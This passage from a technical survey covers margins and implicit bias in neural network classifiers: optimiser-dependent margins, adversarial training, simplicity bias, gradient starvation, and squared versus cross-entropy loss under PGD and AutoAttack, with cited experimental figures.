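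For a network with L layers and a step size proportional to t^α after t steps, Adam maximises a weighted Euclidean parameter-space margin (in the KKT sense) when α is above 1/L − 1/2. A constant step size meets this condition in any network with more than two layers. The weighting depends on the training run. For deep linear networks, Gronich and Vardi prove that no single norm describes all runs, using a construction with two training examples in which different starting weights lead to different boundaries. When α is below 1/L − 1, Adam resembles sign descent. Between these two thresholds, Gronich and Vardi prove the largest-weight result only if the direction of the gradient settles and none of its components vanishes.

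They tested this on three-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 MNIST images and five seeds. In this setting, the two thresholds are about −0.67 and −0.17. The largest-weight margin was highest with step sizes proportional to t^−0.7, and small and falling with constant step sizes. The order stayed the same with Adam's default stability constant, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. That constant matters only once the gradients are very small, when it makes Adam behave like gradient descent. In the experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, this began only at losses below 10⁻⁷, which ordinary training rarely reaches.

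In the example with 10,001 coordinates, the schedule makes no difference. Each weight's gradient is the corresponding coordinate of x times a factor that all the weights share. Adam's division cancels the coordinate, so without the stability constant all the weights move by the same amount and Adam reaches the same ℓ∞ margin of 0.01 as sign descent.

### The price of implicit bias

Adversarial training can make a classifier ignore weak coordinates. In the example, if gradient descent trains on the worst ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, each weight ends up proportional to xⱼ − ε, or zero if that is negative. The ℓ∞ margin is then 0.029 for ε = 0.005, 0.099 for ε = 0.009 and 1 for ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.01 the attacker can reduce every weak coordinate to zero, so weights on those coordinates no longer help in the worst case. The classifier from ordinary training already withstands perturbations of 0.01,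 but training on them makes the margin 50 times as large.

The formula follows from the earlier result that gradient descent then finds the widest Euclidean margin around all the perturbed examples. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for steepest descent in any norm, with that norm replacing the Euclidean one as the measure of the weights. The optimiser therefore still affects which classifier is found, until ε reaches the largest value at which the perturbed data remain separable, because all these classifiers then coincide.

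A mismatch between the optimiser's norm and the attack can reduce accuracy on new perturbed inputs, even when the classifier labels every perturbed training example correctly. Tsilivis and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error. For ℓ∞ attacks, the part of the bound that grows with ε is proportional to ‖w*‖₁ if training minimises the ℓ1 norm, and to √d‖w*‖₂ if it minimises the ℓ2 norm, where w* is the true weight vector. If the label depends on 4 of 512 coordinates, each with a weight of 1, these factors are 4 and about 45. But if the label depends on all the coordinates and each input has only a few nonzero ones, the bounds favour the ℓ2 norm, even against ℓ∞ attacks.

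Tsilivis and colleagues compared coordinate descent with gradient descent in simulations with 512 dimensions and 64 to 1,024 training examples. When both the inputs and the true weights were dense, the two methods generalised about equally well in ordinary training. In adversarial training with few examples, the drop from training to test accuracy under attack was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent.

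Writing the classifier's weights in a different form can remove this disadvantage without a new optimiser. In a diagonal network, each weight of the linear classifier is a difference of two squares, wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ², and gradient descent trains the aⱼ and bⱼ. For a given w, the smallest possible squared length of these parameters is ‖w‖₁, so the usual bias towards a small ℓ2 norm becomes a bias towards a small ℓ1 norm of w. Tsilivis and colleagues prove only that training converges to a KKT point, but in their simulations the diagonal network generalised much better under attack than the plain linear classifier.

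The effect is strong in the example, even with ordinary training. If every aⱼ and bⱼ starts at 0.01, then by the time the strong weight reaches 1, the 10,000 weak weights add up to only 0.18. The ℓ∞ margin is already 0.85, compared with 0.02 for gradient descent on w itself. This happens because each aⱼ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to xⱼ, so the gap between the strong coordinate and the weak ones grows exponentially.

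### How much the optimiser matters in deep networks

The clearest evidence from ordinary training comes from Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2023), in *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods*. They trained networks on seven data sets with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and two adaptive methods, Adam and RMSProp. They tried a wide range of step sizes for each method and kept the model with the best validation accuracy. Test accuracy was similar for all three, but the SGD models were clearly more accurate under random noise and under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Tests on vision transformers and audio data gave similar results.

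Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to how the optimisers treat parts of the input that training leaves unconstrained, such as spatial frequencies that hardly affect accuracy. The adaptive methods often produced networks with larger Lipschitz constants, meaning a looser limit on how fast the output can change with the input. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) also reports that, on a linear problem, the SGD solution is more robust than the adaptive one to both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

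The example with 10,001 coordinates fits these results, since gradient descent beats sign descent in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ columns. It also predicts that adaptive methods would do better against ℓ1 attacks, which Ma and colleagues' main comparison did not include.

Yan and colleagues did test ℓ1 attacks, but only on networks that had been adversarially trained. The table gives the accuracy of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. AdamW is Adam with weight decay. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 (ℓ∞) or change all the values by a total of up to 12 (ℓ1).

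| Attack used in training | Optimiser | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | SGD | 78.6% | 45.8% | 8.1% |
| ℓ∞ | AdamW | 65.2% | 39.6% | 10.1% |
| ℓ1 | SGD | 84.1% | 17.1% | 53.1% |
| ℓ1 | AdamW | 71.5% | 21.8% | 49.6% |
| Both | SGD | 79.2% | 40.8% | 52.2% |
| Both | AdamW | 66.3% | 36.8% | 45.6% |

The linear prediction mostly fails here. AdamW is better than SGD against ℓ1 attacks only after ℓ∞ training, by 2 points. After ℓ1 training, it is better against ℓ∞ attacks instead. Much of AdamW's deficit reflects lower accuracy even without an attack. After training on both attacks, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack is 56% of its accuracy without attack, compared with 52% for SGD. Better tuning of AdamW might therefore narrow the gap.

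After training on both attacks, 39.3% of Muon's predictions withstood all the attacks tested (ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞) at the checkpoint with the best ℓ∞ robustness, compared with 40.4% for SGD and 36.5% for AdamW. At the end of training, Muon led SGD by 37.8% to 35.1%. Muon also did best on a wider network, but SGD was better on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

Which of two steepest descent methods produces the more robust classifier can depend on the architecture. Tsilivis and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 250 MNIST images of 2s and 7s, using ℓ∞ adversarial training with ε = 0.2. Networks trained with sign descent were on average 4.11 percentage points more accurate under attack than those trained with gradient descent, although both methods fitted all the perturbed training images. In convolutional networks trained on all ten digits, gradient descent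 did better, and its lead grew with larger perturbations and fewer training examples. For linear classifiers, the norm of the weights determines the distance to the boundary, but no comparable formula covers these networks.

In adversarial training, the choice of attack matters far more than the choice of optimiser. With SGD, switching the training attack from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 raises accuracy under ℓ1 attack by 45 points, while switching between SGD and AdamW changes it by at most 7 points.

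## A simple feature that stops the others from being learned

Gradient descent spread its weight over too many coordinates in the example with 10,001 coordinates, but a network can also use too few. If one feature is easy to learn but separates the classes by only a narrow gap, the network may learn to use only that feature, even though a boundary that combined it with others would lie much farther from the examples. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit data with simple functions. Researchers often credit it with helping networks generalise, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that it can also produce small margins.

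### One cut or several

They built data sets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly on its own. In a linear feature, the positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and the negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a 5-slab feature, the classes alternate over five intervals, so separating them takes four cuts. A feature is simpler if it needs fewer cuts. The main data set has one linear feature and 49 5-slab features. A random rotation mixes them, so no feature lines up with a single input coordinate.

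All the gaps between neighbouring intervals are 0.2 wide, so a boundary that uses only the linear feature passes 0.1 from the nearest examples. But two examples from opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in each of the 50 features, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. A boundary that uses all the features can stay at least 0.71 away from every example. With 250 features it can stay at least 1.58 away, whereas the linear boundary gives no example a margin above 1.

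To find out which features a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced the values of chosen features with values from other examples drawn at random. They then scored how well the network's outputs still ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is a random one. The score fell to about 0.5 when they randomised the linear feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they randomised all 49 slab features. The outputs also hardly changed in the second case, so the networks had ignored the slabs.

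Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and so did a network trained with 249 slab features. Neither weight decay nor dropout (which switches off random neurons during training) changed this on similar data with 7-slab features. The same networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy once the linear feature was removed, so the cause was not a lack of capacity. The simple feature does not have to be linear. When the networks were given one 5-slab feature and many 7-slab features, they used only the 5-slab one.

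An image version places a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, can distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations of limited Euclidean length that fooled these networks, and the results confirmed that the networks relied on the simplest feature. It made up 99.6% of the perturbation in the main data set and 99.3% in the images. On the synthetic data, networks with different designs had almost the same universal perturbation because they all relied on that feature. This shared reliance is another reason adversarial examples can transfer between networks, besides the class averages in the theorem of Vardi and colleagues.

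Simplicity bias can even reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the linear feature was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each of 49 seven-slab features allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the linear feature and reached about 95% on new data, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings.

Adversarial training enlarged the margin, but only along the simple features. On data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features, the best possible margin was about 0.62 using both kinds and 0.30 using only the 5-slab features. Adversarially trained networks withstood perturbations of up to 0.25 without using the 7-slab features. Training with perturbations of radius 0.3 or more failed, and accuracy fell to 50%.

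### Why the slab features hardly grow

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a two-layer ReLU network without biases. The linear coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The slab coordinate is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. All the other coordinates are noise. For a neuron with output weight v, a gradient step of size η changes the two relevant weights by approximately

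linear: ηv/2, slab: (ηv/4)(P₊ − P₋),

where P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities that the neuron is active on a positive example whose slab coordinate is +1 or −1. Every example pushes the linear weight the same way. The two halves of the positive class push the slab weight in opposite directions, and at the start these pushes nearly cancel. The linear weight therefore grows steadily while the slab weight stays close to its tiny starting value.

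The theorem uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), where q is the output margin. Its gradient with respect to q has constant size until q reaches 1 and is zero after that. The linear coordinate alone brings q close to 1 after about 4/η steps, which is where the theorem's analysis ends.

On these data the network loses little margin. In the two informative coordinates, the linear boundary has a margin of 1, and no boundary can have a margin larger than half the distance between opposite classes, which is √5/2, or about 1.12. Shah and colleagues state that the result also holds when the linear gap is much narrower, in which case the network loses a lot of margin. The proof's explicit conditions require more than 10³⁰⁰ input dimensions, so the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from the experiments.

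### Gradient starvation

Cross-entropy never switches off completely, but its gradient fades in a similar way. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, describe the consequence:

1. The network learns one feature faster than the others, and the output margins of the examples with that feature grow.
2. Each example's influence on the gradient is 1/(1 + exp(q)), the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. It falls from 0.5 at q = 0 to 0.0067 at q = 5.
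3. The other features can only be learned from the same examples, so the signal for learning them is now about 75 times weaker.

A two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons shows this effect when trained to separate two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. When no straight line separates the crescents, the network learns a curved boundary that follows their shape. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate them with a margin of 0.1, the network learns an almost straight boundary that depends only on horizontal position and passes very close to some points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and the Adam optimiser all failed to produce a curved boundary.

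For the theory, Pezeshki and colleagues assume a very wide network in the lazy regime, where the output is a linear function of the weights. They split the training signal into features, each with a strength sⱼ and a weight uᵢⱼ that says how much it contributes to example i. The network's response to feature j is zⱼ = Σ uᵢⱼqᵢ. With a weight decay of strength λ, the response at the end of training is

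zⱼ = (sⱼ²/λ) Σ uᵢⱼpᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the wrong label on example i. A feature thus gets a large response only if the examples it explains still have some error left. If a stronger feature also reduces the error on those examples, the response to the weaker one falls. Their Theorem 2 proves this for two features with a small overlap, using an approximation to the training dynamics.

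In a small test, the strong feature had weights 0.8 and 0.6 on two examples, and the weak one had −0.6 and 0.8. When the equations are solved with λ = 1, raising the strong feature's strength from 2 to 6 while keeping the weak one's at 2 increases the response to the strong feature from 1.46 to 3.62 and reduces the response to the weak one from 0.21 to 0.16.

Starvation explains why learning stops, but simplicity bias can occur without it. In the hinge-loss theorem, every example keeps its full influence while the linear weight grows, yet the cancellation at the start is enough to keep the slab weight almost unchanged.

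### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

Σ [log(1 + exp(−qᵢ)) + ½λqᵢ²].

Each example's loss now has a minimum at a finite output margin, about 3.4 for λ = 0.01. Pushing an easy example beyond that point raises the loss, so learning features that help with the remaining examples reduces the loss more. In the linearised model, every example reaches the same output margin regardless of how strong the features are. In the two-feature test, the weak feature's response stays at one seventh of the strong one's, whereas with weight decay it falls from one seventh to one twenty-third.

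With this penalty, the network learned a curved boundary with a larger margin on the two crescents. Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR images, following the set-up of Nar and colleagues, and attacked it with PGD at a perturbation size of 0.05.

| Data | Training | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 92.8% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | With spectral decoupling | 92.9% | 67.7% |
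| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 69.2% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | With spectral decoupling | 70.5% | 24.9% |

On a third task, telling cats from dogs, they measured how large a perturbation PGD needed to change the label, and the penalty increased this size considerably. The penalty keeps outputs small, so the gain cannot come from the PGD failure described above, which very large outputs can cause. However, they chose the penalty's strength partly by the classifier's accuracy under attack.

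Unlike these image results, an experiment with coloured digits shows that the penalised network learned additional features. In training, the colour matched the label more reliably than the digit's shape did, and in the test the link between colour and label was reversed. Accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with the penalty. On blank images that showed only the colour, both networks were right 9.4% of the time, so both had learned the misleading colour, but the penalised network had also learned the shapes. The tuning in this experiment used the test data, which Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge is not possible in general.

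The penalty discourages relying on one feature but does not rule it out. A network could still use only the horizontal position if its output jumped from −3.4 to 3.4 inside the narrow gap.

### Why the maximum-margin theorems still hold

These results are compatible with the theorems in which gradient descent tends toward a wide margin, because for networks those theorems guarantee only a KKT point for the parameter-space margin.

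In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the simple solution may even have the larger parameter-space margin. If we ignore the noise coordinates, one neuron along the linear coordinate gives both kinds of positive example an output of 1, while two neurons that each point at one kind need weights with a 41% larger squared length to do the same.

The clearest reconciliation is that training can converge to a poor KKT point. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. If the data are linearly separable and contain −x with the opposite label for every x, the network with the largest parameter-space margin is also a simple one, because it is linear. Gradient flow from small enough starting weights finds this network with high probability.

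Adding three points to the data can break this agreement. To any linearly separable data set, Lyu and colleagues add one positive point far out along the maximum-margin direction and two positive points far to either side, just above the linear boundary. Even with infinite training time, gradient flow from small enough starting weights converges with high probability to a linear boundary, although a bent one would give a larger parameter-space margin.

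The input margin can end up much smaller than it needs to be, as a small example shows. The original points are (0, 1), which is positive, and (0, −1), which is negative. The two side points are at (10, 0.01) and (−10, 0.01), and the third is far up the vertical axis. A horizontal boundary through the origin passes only 0.01 from the side points. A boundary that slopes down by 0.1 per unit on both sides stays at least 0.99 from every point. Training doesn't reach this sloping boundary because the distant point dominates the early gradient and turns the neurons towards the vertical. The side points then pull the neurons equally to the left and right, so they never tilt.

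Finite training time may also play a part. Shah and colleagues stopped training once the loss fell below 0.01, which corresponds to an output margin of about 4.6 if every example has the same margin. Since margins improve only logarithmically after that, their experiments do not show what the networks would do if trained indefinitely.

In the linearised model, reducing the weight decay λ towards zero weakens the starvation. When the strong feature has strength 6, the weak feature's response is one twenty-third of the strong one's at λ = 1 and about one fifteenth at λ = 0.01, and the ratio tends to one seventh as λ approaches zero. Part of the starvation in Theorem 2 therefore comes from the fixed weight decay. As λ approaches zero, the solution also approaches the maximum-margin classifier in the linearised network's feature space, although distances in that space differ from distances between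 inputs.

### Adam as a partial counterexample

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) find in *The Rich and the Simple* that the choice of optimiser can weaken simplicity bias. Their data have one negative cluster on the left and two positive clusters on the right, one above the other. They prove that gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network learns a vertical boundary, while sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, learns a bent one closer to the best possible classifier. Gradient flow favours the horizontal direction because the gradient is larger there. Sign descent takes equally large steps in both directions, so it learns the second feature despite the weaker signal.

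The proof uses a loss whose gradient never shrinks, so gradient starvation cannot be the cause here either. With ordinary cross-entropy, the boundaries looked similar, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher.

The difference was larger on digits with a small coloured patch that revealed the label. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours in the test images, the network trained with SGD was 66.6% accurate and the one trained with Adam 86%. The margins of the training images were also generally larger with Adam. Another test used images that combined digits with photographs, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time. Accuracy on the group with the worst results was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so even with Adam the network still relied mostly on the digit.

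Shah and colleagues found no benefit from Adam or RMSProp on their slab data, and Pezeshki and colleagues found none on the crescents. Adam can therefore help a network learn a second feature, but not reliably. Using more features also does not guarantee robustness, since Ma and colleagues found that networks trained with Adam were easier to attack than those trained with SGD.

### Other recent accounts

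Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define simplicity bias without requiring hand-made features. A network has the bias if its output depends mainly on a low-dimensional projection of the input, and they show that this holds for networks with one hidden layer. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work showing that transformers, the design behind large language models, also have the bias, strongly enough to make them fail on some specially constructed noisy data.

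*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes reliance on misleading features to margin maximisation. In its linear setting, a model trained with cross-entropy relies on a shortcut even though another feature predicts the label perfectly. But in the slab data, relying on the simple feature makes the input margin smaller. Methods that enlarge the margin could therefore help on the slab data but not in the linear setting.

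The amount of training data may also affect which features a network learns. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a trade-off between the length of a model's description and the length of the description needed for the labels it fails to predict. They predict that, with more data, networks will switch from simple shortcuts to complex features once the better predictions outweigh the extra complexity, and their results on partly synthetic data matched this prediction. On this account, more data would not lead a network to learn the slabs in the main data set of Shah and colleagues, because the linear feature already predicts every label.

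Reducing simplicity bias is not always the right aim. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) varied the bias in CLIP, a family of models trained on images with captions, and found that the best amount for adversarial robustness differs from the best amount for accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images.

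## Image classifiers: where their margins are small

Researchers built most of the data sets discussed so far, so they knew how large the margin could be. Nobody knows this for photographs, and computing the exact input margin of a large network is impractical. The evidence on image classifiers therefore comes from attacks and from searches for nearby points on the decision boundary. It leaves little doubt that ordinary training produces small margins, but it is less clear whether the theorems explain why.

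### Planes and horses

Nar and colleagues looked inside a network for their linear mechanism, the hidden penalty on the bias. A network's last layer is a linear classifier whose inputs, or features, are the outputs of the penultimate layer. If these features lie on a flat subspace away from the origin, cross-entropy training could leave the last layer with a small margin.

One experiment used a four-layer convolutional network to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10. The network's penultimate layer produced 84 features per image. After cross-entropy training with momentum, the features of the training images occupied only two dimensions. With Adam or batch normalisation, the features spread out more, but 20 principal components still captured almost all the variance.

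Their Proposition 1 explains how training can produce such features. Suppose the penultimate layer is linear, so that the features are φ(x) = Wh(x), where h(x) is the output of the earlier layers, and the last layer computes w·φ(x). Under gradient flow,

rate of change of W = wvᵀ, rate of change of w = Wv,

where v is the sum of h(xᵢ) over the training examples, each multiplied by its label and by the probability of the wrong label. If W starts at zero, each of its columns is always a multiple of w. Then Wv is also a multiple of w, so w keeps its direction and all the features lie on one line. For other starting weights, Nar and colleagues argue that long training has the same effect if h ends with a bounded function such as tanh.

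Low rank alone does not imply a small margin, though Nar and colleagues inferred a poor last-layer margin from the low rank of the features. The linear theorem's bound on the margin is reduced only when the subspace does not contain the origin, and the line in Proposition 1 passes through the origin.

Later work on neural collapse gives another reason for doubt. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) describes this state. When training continues long after the training error reaches zero, the features of each class contract towards their mean, and the last layer assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that this happens with a squared-error loss as well as with cross-entropy. With two classes, the collapsed features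 occupy at most two dimensions, as they did in the plane-horse network. But a boundary halfway between two points has the widest possible margin, so the plane-horse network may have had a good last-layer margin and a poor input margin.

### From features to pixels

A wide margin in the last layer doesn't guarantee a wide margin in the input, because the earlier layers can stretch distances. If K is their Lipschitz constant, the most they can multiply any distance by, then a last-layer margin of M guarantees an input margin of at least M/K. With M = 1 and K = 1,000, the guarantee is 0.001. Multiplying all the features by 100 makes the last-layer margin 100 times as large but leaves every input margin unchanged.

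Nar and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied their pairwise logistic loss to networks. Stretching the features also lowers that loss, and in their experiments the input margins stayed small. They therefore switched to a squared error,

Σ (w·φ(xᵢ) − w·φ(zⱼ) − 1)²,

where the sum again runs over pairs of a positive example xᵢ and a negative example zⱼ. The outputs for each pair should now differ by exactly 1, and a larger difference raises the loss.

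As a partial explanation for the change, they cite earlier work by Nar and Sastry, in which gradient descent on a squared error tends to reach solutions with a small Lipschitz constant. A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let the feature be φ(x) = ux, let the last layer multiply it by a, and take one pair of examples that differ by 1. The loss is (au − 1)², which is zero whenever au = 1, even for u = 100 and a = 0.01. At such a point the sharpest curvature of the loss is 2(a² + u²). Gradient descent with step size η can settle only where the curvature is at most 2/η, which requires

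a² + u² ≤ 1/η.

With η = 0.1, the stretching factor u can't exceed about 3.2. There is no such limit with the logistic loss, because its curvature shrinks as au grows.

### What the plane-horse experiment compares

Both losses gave zero training error. Test accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with the pairwise squared loss. Training with the pairwise loss reached comparable accuracy using only a few percent of the 25 million possible pairs.

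Nar and colleagues then attacked both networks with PGD. Small perturbations fooled the cross-entropy network, but PGD had to change most images a lot to fool the pairwise network. Under attack, the pairwise network was almost equally accurate on training and test images, whereas adversarially trained networks often do much worse on test images. The pairwise network also stayed much more accurate than the cross-entropy network under the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation that closes the gap between the class scores.

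This comparison changes two things at once, since the new loss uses pairs and also a squared error. A short calculation suggests that the pairing matters little. Let fᵢ be the outputs on n positive examples, with mean f̄, and gⱼ the outputs on n negative ones, with mean ḡ. Then

(1/n) Σ (fᵢ − gⱼ − 1)² = Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² + Σ (gⱼ − ḡ)² + n(f̄ − ḡ − 1)².

The ordinary squared loss with targets of +½ and −½ and the best possible bias gives the same expression, except that the last term has a factor of n/2 instead of n. The experiment therefore mostly compares squared error with cross-entropy. This calculation gives no reason to expect the ordinary squared loss to do much worse than Nar and colleagues' loss, although they predicted that other well-known losses would probably fail too.

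The evidence is thin, with one two-class task, one small network and two attacks that both follow gradients. *Persistency of Excitation for Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), a follow-up, extends the analysis to networks with low-dimensional features on several layers. It proposes a training scheme based on the control-theory idea that the signals reaching the weights must vary enough to affect all of them. Spectral decoupling, which also stops the outputs from growing, produced a similar gain in a similar set-up, but those results also rely on PGD.

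### Squared loss under stronger attacks

Gradient masking is the name for the problem described above, in which uninformative gradients make PGD fail on a fragile network. The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced a year after the plane-horse experiment. It combines four attacks:

- two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one using cross-entropy and the other a ratio of score differences;
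- FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary point;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that gradient masking does not affect Square Attack. An attacker can also get around masking by computing the perturbation on a different network and relying on it to transfer to the target.

Hu and colleagues compared cross-entropy with squared loss under PGD and AutoAttack. They averaged five runs and changed only the loss, apart from picking the better of two standard combinations of step size and batch size. The table gives accuracies when the attack can change each pixel value by up to 2/255.

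| Data and network | Loss | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 95.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Squared | 95.0% | 30.5% | 4.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Cross-entropy | 93.9% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Squared | 95.0% | 37.5% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Cross-entropy | 79.8% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Squared | 78.9% | 13.8% | 3.7% |

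For the Wide ResNet, the squared loss has a 36-point lead in accuracy under PGD but only a 5-point lead under AutoAttack. At 4/255, every network's accuracy falls below 0.2% under AutoAttack, so nearly all images have an ℓ∞ margin below 4/255 with either loss. Most of the apparent gain arose because PGD missed adversarial examples that AutoAttack found, and the same may be true of the plane-horse result. The Carlini-Wagner test makes that somewhat less likely but doesn't rule it out.

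Squared loss is a poor guide for attacks because it also penalises outputs that are too confident. If the target is 1 and the output is 1, raising the output to 3 increases the loss as much as lowering it to −1, but only the second change flips the label. Hu and colleagues therefore ran PGD with cross-entropy even on the networks they trained with squared loss. They also tried an attack based on the angle between the output and target vectors, but it rarely worked better.

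In adversarial training, the squared loss modestly improves accuracy under AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, that accuracy rose from 37.1% to 40.5% with three-step PGD training, and from 41.9% to 44.8% with seven steps. However, *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) reports that the squared loss slightly reduces the drop in robustness late in adversarial training but does not significantly improve performance. One of its versions compares softmax probabilities with the targets, whereas Hu and colleagues use the raw outputs. Probabilities reach 0 and 1 only for infinite scores, so in that version larger scores keep lowering the loss, as they do with cross-entropy.

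Hu and colleagues also prove a margin guarantee for squared loss. It covers very wide two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime and two classes with a gap between them. With high probability, the boundary stays at least a distance C from every possible input of either class, and C doesn't shrink as the training set grows. The theorem gives no value for C, which may be tiny in high dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the earlier result that perturbations of order 1/√d fool lazily trained networks.

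A remark extends the guarantee to ℓ∞ perturbations but puts the factor √d on the wrong side. The guaranteed ℓ∞ margin is only C/√d.

### Margins by frequency

Attacks that can perturb an image in any direction show that the margin is small, but not in which directions it is small. To measure the margin in different directions, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns. In low-frequency patterns, brightness changes slowly across the image, and in high-frequency patterns, it alternates between neighbouring pixels. They grouped patterns of similar frequency into subspaces and ran DeepFool, confining the perturbation to one subspace at a time. They let pixel values leave the valid range because they were measuring the distance to the boundary and didn't need a plausible image.

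The size of the subspace affects these distances. For a linear classifier, the margin within a randomly oriented subspace of S out of D dimensions is about √(D/S) times the full margin. Even if the classifier were equally sensitive to all frequencies, its margin within an 8 by 8 block of frequencies from a 224 by 224 image would be about 28 times the full margin. Margins are therefore best compared between blocks of the same size.

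A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and LeNet (a small convolutional network) trained on MNIST had small margins at low frequencies and large margins at high frequencies. A DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10 had margins of similar size at all frequencies.

To find out whether the data or the architecture caused this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On MNIST and ImageNet the margins largely swapped too, though not exactly. The architecture was the same, so where the margins are small must depend on the data.

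They then removed the high-frequency features from the CIFAR-10 images, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 frequencies, and trained a DenseNet on the result. Its margins at high frequencies were large, and its accuracy on the original test images was only about 3 points lower than that of a normally trained network. The normally trained network classified 27% of the filtered images correctly. It had boundaries in the high frequencies, so removing those frequencies acted as a large perturbation.

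Retraining the normal network for a few more passes on the filtered images also removed its sensitivity to high frequencies. This is surprising given the theory of off-subspace weights, in which training never changes the weights along directions missing from the data. The likely reason is that a convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in an image. Small patches of a filtered image still vary at least slightly in every direction, so all the filter weights get a gradient.

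Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that networks create boundaries only along directions that help to distinguish the classes. ImageNet classifiers have their smallest directional margins at low frequencies, where natural images vary most. The idea that small margins come from low-variance directions fits CIFAR-10 better, since its high frequencies vary little and still have small margins. But each frequency block covers many directions, and even in ImageNet, some combinations of low-frequency patterns may hardly vary.

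Training time may also affect such measurements. Haldar and colleagues argue that the decision boundary can keep improving along low-variance directions after accuracy has levelled off.

### Small changes to the training data

The position of the boundary can be very sensitive to the training data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show this with artificial data in 100 dimensions. The first coordinate is ε for positive examples and −ε for negative ones. Along the second coordinate, the classes alternate in 12 groups spaced 10 apart. The other 98 coordinates contain noise. Measured in the two noise-free coordinates, a boundary that passes between the groups can stay 5 away from every example, while a straight boundary that uses only the first coordinate has a margin of ε.

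A network with ten hidden layers used the alternating pattern when ε was below 0.2. Above 0.5, it switched abruptly to the straight boundary, which reduces the available margin by a factor of almost ten. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases, and the random seed made no difference. Weight decay of 0.001 prevented the network from fitting the data at all, rather than making the straight boundary appear earlier.

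The switch is an example of simplicity bias, but it also shows a limit of that bias, because with a small enough ε the network separated the classes with eleven cuts instead of one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjecture that training favours boundaries where a straight path can join any two examples of the same class without leaving that class's region. Such paths are hard to fit when ε is tiny.

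Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use the same sensitivity to explain adversarial training. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the training perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency, but the margin grew most at high frequencies. The ImageNet network showed the same growth, even though its high-frequency margins were already much larger than the training perturbations. Adversarial training therefore does more than push the boundary away by the size of the perturbation. They argue that it hides some features from the network, which then stops placing boundaries along them.

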